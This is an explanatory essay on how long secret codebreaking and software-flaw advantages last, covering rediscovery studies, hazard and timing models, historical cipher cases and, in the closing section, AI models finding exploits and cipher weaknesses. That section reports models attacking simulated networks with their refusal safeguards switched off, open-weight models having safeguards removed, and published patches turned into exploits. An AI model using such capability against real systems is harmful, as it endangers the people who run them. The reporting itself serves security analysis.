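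Ablon and Bogart checked whether the public later found flaws that one expert group had kept secret, while Herr and colleagues started with flaws that somebody had already reported and checked whether anyone else reported them too. Many of the reported flaws were probably easier to find, because many people who report flaws use automatic tools, while exploit developers often search by hand in complicated parts of a program.

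Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs schemes rewarding people for finding flaws, support this explanation. Its users rediscovered 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1 per cent in the next category down. Herr and colleagues had already limited most of their sample to serious flaws, but not every serious flaw is useful to a spy.

The studies also covered different software. All four of Herr's sources were open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, while about 60 per cent of the flaws RAND studied were in closed products, mainly Microsoft's. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Ablon and Bogart found that flaws lasted about equally long in open and closed software.

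Herr's method also misses many rediscoveries. Few people report a flaw again once a company has published a repair, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the repair. Records can be incomplete even for that period. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for more than two years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher.

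RAND's sample is probably closer to what an intelligence agency keeps, though it comes from a single group. Neither study could count flaws that a rival agency found and kept secret, so both rates likely underestimate the chance that someone else has an agency's flaw. Ablon and Bogart point out that two secret groups might share more flaws than their figures suggest, because the groups want similar things, or fewer, because each needs only a few flaws in any one product.

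### "Nobody but us"

Hut 8 could keep quiet about Enigma's weaknesses without endangering British messages, because the British did not use Enigma. A modern agency that keeps a software flaw secret usually puts its own country at risk. As CyberScoop explains, people all over the world run the same programs, so a criminal or foreign government that finds a flaw the NSA has kept secret can use it against Americans. US officials use a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the software's maker.

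One argument for keeping a flaw secret is that "nobody but us" could exploit it. The argument is most convincing when an attack needs something that rivals cannot easily get, such as an enormous computer or a secret number like the one behind Dual_EC_DRBG's possible back door. An ordinary software flaw lacks this protection. The group in RAND's study typically needed 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so anyone with similar skills who learned of a flaw could soon use it.

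The tools that the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017 allow a rough test of how often flaws are independently rediscovered. One tool in the first release, whose files dated from 2013, attacked Cisco firewalls through a flaw that Cisco still did not know about in 2016. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious flaws in the later release, only one had already appeared in someone else's attacks and been patched. They warn against reading much into this 20 per cent rate, because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five flaws made up or how typical they were.

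The NSA was apparently right that outsiders would not find most of these flaws quickly, but it still lost them because somebody obtained its tools. Microsoft patched one of the flaws in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit for it. In May the WannaCry worm used that flaw to spread worldwide through unpatched computers. The studies measure only rediscovery, but an agency that keeps an ordinary flaw secret also has to consider theft.

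### What speeds up rediscovery

More searchers make rediscovery more likely. If each of ten people has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. With a hundred people, it is about 63 per cent. Real searchers differ in skill and copy one another, so this is only a rough guide. In Herr's data, almost nobody rediscovered a flaw in Chrome in 2009, the year after its release, perhaps because few people were examining it yet. Ablon and Bogart suggest that some old flaws survive only because researchers have lost interest in flaws of that kind.

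Shared tools lead people to the same flaws. A fuzzer, for example, feeds junk data to a program until it crashes, and somebody then examines the crash for a flaw. Two people who run the same fuzzer on the same browser may well find the same flaw, and AI systems that search for flaws could have a similar effect. Herr and colleagues count this as independent discovery because criminals can download a fuzzer too, though some critics might not. Exploit developers who work by hand told Ablon and Bogart that they did so partly to find flaws that the tools miss.

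Knowing that a flaw exists also makes it easier to find. Experienced developers said that a hint about a flaw in a particular piece of code was enough for them to locate it, and that researchers rush to any program in which someone has just reported one. For this reason, many avoid mentioning their discoveries even hypothetically.

A vaguer hint may not help much. Cocks and his colleagues at GCHQ could read Ellis's argument that public keys were possible, but almost four years passed before Cocks found a practical method. Anyone who studied DES could see that IBM had chosen the S-boxes carefully and would not say why. Researchers worked out several of the design rules from the tables, but they were looking for a hidden weakness. Outsiders did not recognize until the late 1980s that the rules defended against an attack they had not known about.

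## Models of how long a secret advantage lasts

A codebreaking agency faces every threat to its advantage at the same time. While it guards against a leak to the newspapers, its rival may be printing a new codebook for unrelated reasons. Engineers have a simple way of combining such risks for machines that stop when any one of several parts fails. Other researchers have modelled what the risk depends on, including how often the owner uses the secret and how many people know about it.

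### Combining several risks

Suppose the hazard rate, the chance of losing an advantage still held, is the same every year, and call it λ. The chance of still having the advantage after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*), where e is a constant of about 2.718. That chance falls to one half when

*t* = ln 2 ÷ λ ≈ 0.693 ÷ λ

which is the half-life. A rate of 0.10 a year gives a half-life of 6.9 years. The average life is 1 ÷ λ, or ten years, which is longer because a few advantages last a very long time.

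In an invented case, a state reads a rival's messages and faces a yearly rate of 0.20 for a cipher change, 0.10 for a spy and 0.05 for a public leak. Its chances of avoiding each of these for a year are about 0.819, 0.905 and 0.951. It keeps the advantage only if it avoids all three, and if the risks are independent, the chance of that is the product of the three chances, about 0.705. This equals e^(−0.35), because multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, and the three rates sum to 0.35. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-560* (2001) gives the same rule for any system that fails when one component fails.

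| Risks the state faces | Total yearly rate | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher change, spy and leak | 0.35 | 2.0 years |
| Cipher change and spy | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| Cipher change and leak | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| Spy and leak | 0.15 | 4.6 years |

Stopping every public leak would lengthen the half-life by only four months. The state would gain far more if it could keep the rival from changing its ciphers, but it has much less control over that.

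The calculation is reliable only if its assumptions hold. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, recommends assuming a constant failure rate for the long middle part of a product's life, after early faults have appeared and before parts begin to wear out. The software exploits in RAND's data fit a constant rate fairly closely. Given their half-life of 5.07 years, a constant rate would mean that a quarter failed within 2.1 years and three quarters within 10.1. The actual figures were about 1.5 and 9.5 years.

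A codebreaker's risk can jump on a particular day, as Hut 8's did in March 1943, when the Germans were about to issue a new weather book. The calculation still works with a different constant rate for each period, as NIST suggests. If the rate is 0.10 a year for two years and then rises to 0.50, the half-life is about three years, because that is when the accumulated risk reaches 0.693 (2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.50 = 0.70).

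The assumption that the causes of loss are independent is harder to defend. In 1948 the Soviet Union probably changed some ciphers because of Weisband's reports, so an analyst who recorded that loss under both "spy" and "cipher change" would count it twice. The cipher-change rate should include only changes the rival would have made anyway.

### When to use a secret

The owner's behaviour also affects the risk. In *The rational timing of surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) compared several means of surprising an opponent, including cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons. He pointed out that a government usually has to risk revealing such a resource to benefit from it, so it must decide whether to use the resource now or save it for something more important. Axelrod and Rumen Iliev, a colleague at the University of Michigan, later adapted this model to computer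 attacks.

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), describe an owner who learns at the start of each year how much is at stake. The owner does not know what future years will bring, but does know how often high and low stakes occur. The resource has two properties:

- Stealth (*S*) is the chance that it survives a year in which the owner uses it.
- Persistence (*P*) is the chance that it survives a year in which the owner does not.

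For a codebreaker, using the resource means acting on a decrypted message, because reading one reveals nothing to the rival. Persistence is below 1 because the rival may change its cipher even if the codebreaker doesn't act.

The owner's best policy is to pick a threshold, *T*, and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let *q* be the chance that they do so in a given year, and *G* the average gain in the years when they do. The owner also cares somewhat less about later gains, so a discount, *w*, of 0.9 means that a gain next year counts for 90 per cent of the same gain today. The value of the resource, *V*, is then

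*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*

The part with *q* covers a year of use, in which the owner collects *G* and has a chance *S* of keeping a resource still worth *V*. The rest covers a year of waiting, when the owner collects nothing but has the better chance *P* of keeping it. Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *qG* ÷ [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die, so that each year's stakes are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6. Suppose Persistence is 0.8, Stealth is 0.4, and the owner acts on a 3 or higher. This happens in four years out of six, with an average gain of 4.5, so *qG* is 3. The divisor is (1 − 0.72) + (⅔ × 0.9 × 0.4), or 0.52, which makes the resource worth 5.77. Their results for a Persistence of 0.8 include these:

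| Lowest roll on which the owner acts | Stealth 0.4 | Stealth 0.6 | Stealth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.94 | 3.23 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 5.39 | 6.55 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 6.76 | 8.93 |
| 3 | **5.77** | 7.50 | 10.71 |
| 2 | 5.75 | **7.75** | 11.90 |
| 1 (always act) | 5.47 | 7.61 | **12.50** |

With a Stealth of 0.4, the best threshold is 3. With a Stealth of 0.8, using the resource adds no risk, so the owner should use it every year. Higher Persistence instead favours waiting, because a resource that will probably still be there next year is worth saving.

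An advantage that lasts longer can therefore be worth less. At a Stealth of 0.4, an owner who acts only on a 6 has a 73 per cent chance of keeping the resource through an average year, which gives it a half-life of about 2.2 years. An owner who acts on a 3 or higher has a half-life of only 1.1 years but gets almost twice the value. If Allied commanders had never acted on Ultra, they could have protected it longer, but it would have saved no convoys. Cover stories raised the Stealth of each use and let commanders act more often.

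Stakes in war and diplomacy are usually less even than the faces of an ordinary die, so Axelrod and Iliev suggest a second die with faces worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If Persistence is again 0.8 and Stealth 0.4, the formula gives a best threshold of 8 and a value of about 20.3, compared with about 16.4 for always acting. Patience is therefore worth more when a few events are very important.

If the owner of a secret is waiting for a crisis to use it, the victim can go years without seeing signs of a breach and still know little about whether its systems are secure. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders might be overconfident in predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

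### Two applications and several objections

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. The worm relied on four zero-day vulnerabilities, so its Persistence was probably low. If it needed all four, their hazard rates add, and at the rate in RAND's data it would have had a half-life of about fifteen months even if unused. Its makers also hid it well enough that it went undetected for seventeen months. Low Persistence and high Stealth both favour early use, and the attackers seem to have used it as soon as they could.

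Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's restriction on rare-earth exports in September 2010. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of these materials, which electronics manufacturers need, and it stopped shipments during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat as effectively again. China would probably have kept this power for years if it had waited, so Axelrod and Iliev think it should have saved the threat for a more important dispute.

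Both readings are plausible, but they do little to test the model. A post on a University of Kent blog noted that Axelrod and Iliev never put numbers into the formula for their historical cases. Nobody measured Stuxnet's Stealth before the attack, and it is easy to call an attack well timed after learning how long it stayed hidden.

Elisabeth Paulson and Christopher Griffin of Penn State University raise further problems. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that Axelrod and Iliev define stakes too vaguely, and that politicians in a tense atmosphere may regard every situation as high-stakes. They also think next year's stakes should depend on this year's, whereas each roll of a die is independent. And the formula has no separate term for the harm that follows discovery, such as Germany's anger when it learned of the alleged American bugging of its chancellor's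 phone. (Axelrod and Iliev do say that the gain should include such costs, but their die game leaves them out.)

Paulson and Griffin propose a model that subtracts these losses. They prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily, the owner should either use the weapon immediately or never use it. This rule is simpler than a threshold, but it still requires estimates of the gains and losses. For Stuxnet, they use a gain of 5 and a loss of 2, neither of which they derive from data.

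Axelrod and Iliev are more optimistic about estimating Stealth and Persistence from past cases. They mention a finding that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average, which implies a yearly Stealth of about 0.31 if the hazard rate was constant. RAND's half-life would put Persistence at about 0.87. With these two values, the best threshold in the ordinary die game is again 3. But Axelrod and Iliev put Persistence close to 1, based on an older finding that outsiders rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of browser flaws in three years. Later studies by Herr and colleagues found considerably more rediscovery.

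Imprecise estimates may be good enough for some decisions. In the table, an owner who wrongly thinks Stealth is 0.8 will always act, and if it is really 0.4 he gets 5.47 instead of the 5.77 he could have had, about 5 per cent less. On the die with doubling stakes, the same mistake loses him 19 per cent. The loss therefore depends a good deal on how the stakes are distributed, which Paulson and Griffin reasonably consider the least measurable input.

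Stealth also depends on what the rival is looking for. Axelrod and Iliev treat stealth as a fixed number and leave the contest between two thinking opponents to later research. *Spies in a barrel* (2025) models part of that contest, in which a state learns about foreign agents from their earlier actions and the agents can hold back to prevent this. Weisband asked for that kind of restraint in July 1948, when he urged Moscow to change its ciphers more slowly.

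### How risk grows with the number who know

The physicist David Robert Grimes wanted to show that large scientific conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that any leak by an insider exposes the secret, and that each insider has the same small chance, *p*, of leaking in a year. If *N* people know, the chance that none of them leaks in a year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The yearly rate of exposure, φ, and the chance of exposure within *t* years, *L*, are then

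φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

*L* = 1 − e^(−φ*t*)

To estimate *p*, Grimes took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had been at least 50 per cent likely to come out by the time it did. The NSA's PRISM programme had lasted about six years when Snowden revealed it, so φ is at least 0.693 ÷ 6, or 0.116. He counted the NSA's entire staff of about 30,000 as insiders and calculated the value of *p* that gives this rate.

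| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| US health officials' denial of treatment to Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee, Alabama | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI's use of unsound forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes uses the lowest figure for his predictions, because it is the most favourable to the conspirators. Half-lives calculated with the lowest and highest figures are very different:

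| People who know | Half-life with lowest *p* | Half-life with highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 10,000 | 17.3 years | 0.8 years |
| 1,000 | 170 years | 3.2 years |

Grimes started from the PRISM case, so the figure of six years for 30,000 people necessarily matches it. For 10,000 people, the half-life is a little under three times as long.

Bletchley Park allows a rough check of these values of *p*. It had about 10,000 staff near the end of the war, and Britain kept their work secret from 1945 until Winterbotham's book in 1974. With the lowest *p*, a secret of that size has about a 31 per cent chance of lasting 29 years, so the outcome is unsurprising. It would have almost no chance with the highest *p*, so wartime codebreakers were evidently much more discreet than the FBI figure implies. Ultra may not be typical, though, because it is famous partly for how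 long the secret lasted.

The model is useless for the Walker ring because *p* is an average over thousands of people, which is a poor guide to how a handful will behave. If ten people knew about Walker's spying, the lowest *p* gives a half-life of about 17,000 years and the highest about 280. The ring lasted less than eighteen years, and it ended because Walker's former wife had reasons to report him that few NSA employees share.

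According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by exposing it. This is a better way to think about such cases. Walker's ring became more defectible after his divorce, though no more people knew about it. Snowden faced severe punishment, but evidently thought the disclosure was worth it.

### Problems with the three cases

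Critics attacked Grimes's estimate of *p* almost immediately. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three cases were far too few and that the numbers of insiders were guesses. Using the NSA's whole workforce assumes that every employee, including the janitors, knew about PRISM, when perhaps only hundreds or even fewer did.

Grimes anticipated part of this objection. He deliberately chose large numbers of insiders, because they make *p* smaller and so favour the conspirators. But a smaller *p* favours them only if the insiders of the next secret are counted more strictly. If just 1,000 people knew about PRISM, *p* would be about thirty times higher, and another secret with 1,000 informed insiders would have a half-life of six years, rather than the 170 in the table above. So the model can at best compare secrets whose insiders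 have been counted in the same way.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the three cases have little in common. Doctors published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, so the main secret was what they told the patients. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who argued that Grimes's model is about conspirators who talk, but none of the people who exposed these secrets had been conspirators. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly answer that all three worked inside the institutions involved. That is reasonable, but it makes the number of possible leakers even harder to count, because it includes everyone who might have come across the secret.

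The paper also contained a mathematical mistake, because Grimes had put a changing rate into a formula that works only for a constant one. As a result, in his curves for groups whose members gradually die, the chance that the secret had already come out eventually fell. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016), a reader on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes fixed the equations within weeks, and *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) correctly says that the results for groups of constant size did not change.

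His formula also overstates how long very large groups can keep a secret. φ is the chance of at least one leak in a year, so it can never exceed 1, and the half-life can never fall below 0.69 years however many people know. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes used almost the same *p* but worked in weeks. He found that a secret among about 887,000 drug-company employees would have an even chance of exposure in 11 weeks, whereas the yearly version of the formula gives about 37 weeks. Using *N* × *p* as the rate would avoid the problem, and for 30,000 people it would only reduce the half-life from 6.0 years to about 5.6.

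Most of these faults affect the numbers more than the basic idea, which is sound enough: if people are equally likely to leak, doubling the number who know a secret roughly doubles the risk. That is a good reason to limit access, as the US Navy did when it let only three people handle Ultra in its submarine-tracking office. But Grimes's *p* is not a reliable basis for predicting when a particular secret will come out.

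### Whether secrets now last less long

The hazard rate for a given kind of secret may also change from decade to decade. In his Just Security article, Swire argues that it has risen for government secrets.

Newspapers used to be able to stop a leak. *The New York Times*, for example, held back a story about warrantless wiretaps from before the 2004 election until December 2005. Now, a leaker can put files on the web without an editor's help. Outsiders can also piece together secrets from small clues, as spy agencies have long done. Amateur astronomers track spy satellites, and contractors looking for their next job have listed the names of classified programmes on LinkedIn.

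Nobody Swire spoke to in the intelligence agencies called Snowden a whistleblower, but one leader at a large Silicon Valley company guessed that more than 90 per cent of its employees would. The agencies recruit from the same pool of technical staff, so in Grimes's terms, *p* may have risen for the people they most need.

Collection methods have changed too. A Cold War listening post outside the Soviet Union gave its targets no sign that it was recording them, whereas an agency that breaks into a computer may set off an alarm, so its methods have less Stealth in Axelrod and Iliev's sense. Agencies also depend on more companies, some of them very small. Instagram had 30 million users and 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012. Targets now use the same phones and software as everyone else, as *Nobody But Us* (Buchanan, 2017) also observes, so an insider can more easily argue that the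 public has a right to know.

Swire concludes that officials should apply a "front-page test" by considering how outsiders would react if they read about an operation in the newspaper. The discounting in Axelrod and Iliev's model shows why this test matters more when secrets have a shorter half-life. Suppose disclosure would do harm worth 100, and harm next year counts for 90 per cent of the same harm today. The expected harm, discounted to today, is about 21 if the half-life is 25 years and about 57 if it is five years.

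All this has probably raised the risk of public leaks, but codebreaking advantages may not end much sooner as a result. In the invented example with three risks, doubling the leak rate from 0.05 to 0.10 shortens the half-life only from 2.0 years to 1.7, because cipher changes and spies already account for most of the risk. Some newer changes, such as the electronic distribution of keys, may make advantages last longer.

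### The historical cases compared

Many of the dates below are approximate because codebreakers seldom gain or lose everything on a single day. Grimes estimates that PRISM ran for six years before it was exposed, which implies that it started in about 2007.

| Advantage | Start | End | What ended it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain reads Soviet diplomatic telegrams | About 1921 | 1927 | Baldwin reads telegrams aloud, and Moscow adopts one-time pads | Very little; Americans read some wartime telegrams from 1946 |
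| US Navy reads Japanese naval codes | Before 1931 | 1931 | New systems, perhaps hastened by Yardley's book | Navy expects to need at least two years |
| Britain reads U-boats' Enigma | June 1941 | 1 February 1942 | New machine, key and weather book | 13 December 1942 |
| US Navy reads Japan's main fleet code | By June 1942 | 15 August 1942 | Code change, perhaps prompted by the *Tribune* | Nearly four months |
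| Germany reads the Allied convoy cipher | By 1942 | 10 June 1943 | Allies find a convoy's position in a German message | Partial, by October 1943 |
| Allies read high-level Soviet ciphers | Between 1945 and 1948 | From mid-1948 | Cipher changes, probably hastened by Weisband | Still poor in 1952 |
| Soviet Union buys KL-7 secrets from Helmich | 1963 | 1966 | Helmich loses his clearance and leaves the army | Walker sells Navy keys from October 1967 |
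| Soviet Union buys keys from Walker and Whitworth | October 1967 | May 1985 | Walker's former wife reports him | None known |
| United States alone knows differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | Outsiders find and publish the method | Impossible after publication |
| NSA collects through PRISM in secret | About 2007 | June 2013 | Snowden gives documents to journalists | Not needed; collection grows |

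The PRISM case shows why a count of exposed secrets should record separately whether the advantage was lost. Grimes treats exposure as the end of a secret, but the NSA kept collecting data after PRISM was exposed. Hagen similarly points out that a conspiracy can succeed even if people find out about it later.

In seven of the cases, the start and end of the advantage are roughly known. These advantages lasted from eight months to almost eighteen years, with a median of about six years. That median is not a reliable estimate of the half-life of codebreaking advantages, because the table leaves out any that were never revealed.

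Estimates based only on advantages that have ended can be much too short. Suppose a hundred advantages begin on the same day, each with a half-life of ten years. Ten years later, about fifty have ended, half of them within about four years. A historian who can see only those fifty would estimate a half-life of about four years instead of ten, because the longest-lived advantages are still secret. RAND's researchers avoided this error because the exploit developers showed them which exploits still worked, but no government has given historians a similar list of the ciphers it can read.

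The historian's estimate improves with time if governments eventually open their files. After fifty years, about 97 of the hundred advantages would have ended, and the estimate would be 9.5 years. The wartime cases are therefore somewhat better evidence than the recent ones. Some wartime advantages, such as the American reading of Baron Oshima's reports, lasted until the war ended, and historians know about them only because Britain and the United States later released the records. But governments choose what to release, and much of NSA's history of the Soviet ciphers is still blacked out.

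The record may also be biased towards long-lived advantages, because history books seldom cover cases such as a codebreaker reading a minor cipher for three weeks before the key changes. However, the table also omits advantages that are still secret today, all of which would push the figure up. The table could therefore understate or overstate how long advantages usually last.

The causes in the table are probably unrepresentative too. A newspaper story is public from the start, and prosecutors may put a captured spy on trial, but when a rival routinely replaces a cipher, the only record of the loss may be in the codebreakers' secret files. So routine cipher changes probably ended a larger share of advantages than the table suggests. Some spies, such as Helmich, also leave no public trace for years.

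## Secret software flaws and cipher breaks found by AI

An agency that knows of a software flaw nobody else has found is in much the same position as Hut 8 in the autumn of 1941. It can get into a target's computers only until somebody repairs the flaw, which may happen even if the target suspects nothing. Agencies used to depend on human experts to find such flaws. In 2026 AI models began finding them by the thousand, and also found weaknesses in the mathematics of some ciphers. Secret knowledge of these flaws and weaknesses is closer to codebreaking than any other advantage a secret AI system might give its owner, because it works only while the target is unaware.

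### A patch as a cipher change

When a software maker learns of a flaw, it issues a patch that replaces the faulty code. An intruder who relied on the flaw can no longer use it against anyone who has installed the patch, just as Hut 8 could not make weather cribs after the German navy issued a new weather book.

The German navy could order every U-boat in the Atlantic to change ciphers on the same day, but a software maker has less control over when its users install a patch. When the WannaCry worm spread, many computer owners had still not installed a two-month-old patch. Makers also stop issuing patches for old products, and a hospital or factory may keep a machine running long after that. An agency might lose access to a target's new laptops but go on using the same flaw in an old server for years. Automatic updates help the target, because a browser that updates itself can close a flaw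 for millions of people within days, much faster than any navy could distribute codebooks.

A patch can also show outsiders where the flaw was, whereas nobody could have learned from the four-rotor Enigma how Hut 8 had been breaking the old machine. The Firefox browser's code is public, so a repair can appear there before the new version reaches users. *Open-weight models*, a page by the American research group Epoch AI, summarizes an October 2026 test of whether AI could exploit this delay. The group used GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the published repairs into working attacks at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

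Software researchers normally wait before they describe a flaw in public. Anthropic, an American AI company, says the convention is to wait 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. The delay protects users less if an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch.

### How fast the ability spread in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release.

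Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thought these skills were a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a company can't keep these skills to itself by hiding a technique, because rivals will acquire them just by building better models.

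Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and built harder networks.

| AISI's report | Model | Simulated network | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
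| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 that finished |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI used stronger security controls for the Zero Energy network and did not plant a way in. The network took five months to build. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. AISI's chief executive said he had expected the network to resist attack for much longer.

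The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. But a government or company with its own secret model could also switch off its safeguards, so the results are a reasonable guide to what it could do with that model.

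AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow about sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than expected even at the faster rate.

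Open-weight models spread the ability furthest. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models and remove their safeguards. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. In July AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, but warned that open-weight models might not make the same jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had recently made.

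Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes that restricting access to such models no longer achieves much. That goes slightly too far, because six months is enough time to patch a browser, though not nearly enough to replace old equipment.

### What restricted models found, and how much was fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and other widely used software. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the twelve main partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and that Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organizations.

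Repairs came much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and to its knowledge they had patched 97, according to a notice from its public record quoted in Openwall (2026). Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck checked the record again and counted 202 fixed flaws. That was 0.8 per cent of all findings, which implies a total of about 26,000. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer.

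Anthropic held back most of its findings but still reported flaws faster than maintainers repaired them, so the number of reported flaws waiting for a confirmed fix grew from 1,499 in May to 2,096. People have to check each finding and write and test each patch, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

These figures may make repair look slower than it was. The site devtake reports that in a single Firefox release in April, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Anthropic's record listed fewer patches than that in total a month later, so it evidently omits some repairs. Large companies with full-time security staff can probably keep up better than the volunteers who maintain many open-source projects.

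In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier finds it odd that maintainers had patched so few flaws and objects that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold descriptions of unpatched flaws, but it could publish more about how serious they are and how it confirmed them. VulnCheck counted 245 withdrawn findings, more than the number fixed, so many of the 26,000 may not be usable flaws. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, people using other models could find many of the same flaws, and a secret stock of them would not last long.

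A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing. Anthropic compiled its list to help defenders, but a thief who copied it would know of more flaws than most intelligence agencies could have found by hand. The NSA lost its tools to the Shadow Brokers in much the same way.

### Which ciphers are affected

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on ciphers that Mythos Preview had found largely by itself, at a cost of about $100,000 each. The first was on HAWK, a proposed method for signing files and messages so that the recipient can check who sent them. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but the model found the weakness in about 60 hours, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

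Anthropic described this as halving the strength of HAWK's keys. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) gives a more cautious estimate for a larger version of HAWK, designed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break. He thinks the attack reduces this to at most 2¹⁰⁸ steps, and perhaps as few as 2⁸¹, but calls it impractical either way. The weakness was still serious enough for HAWK's designers to withdraw the scheme from the US standards agency's competition, according to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

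The second attack was on AES, which has replaced DES as the standard cipher for most data. It works only on a version of AES cut from ten rounds to seven, and it needs about 4 × 10³¹ messages chosen by the attacker. The attack on DES that Coppersmith dismissed as infeasible would need far fewer. Aumasson suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be the more important result.

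| Cipher or method | What AI found | Is it in use, and is it affected? |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Attack on the full scheme, practical only for the smallest version | Never in use; withdrawn |
| AES | Faster attack on 7 of 10 rounds | In very wide use; full cipher unaffected |
| LEA, for small devices | Practical attack on 13 of 24 rounds | An international standard; full cipher unaffected |
| Serpent | Practical attack on 6 of 32 rounds | Full cipher unaffected |
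| RSA and elliptic-curve methods | Unpublished | In very wide use; probably affected |

Other researchers got similar results. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published designs. The faults were in how the designers had built each scheme, not in the hard mathematical problem underneath. In a set of 191 codebreaking tasks reported by The Hacker News (2026), five models each broke six to twelve full-strength schemes in the harder group.

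The last row of the table is based on much less information. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an unreleased model, which worried leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Birch noticed that none of the results were about cryptography. He also passed on reports that AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their internal models could break important systems.

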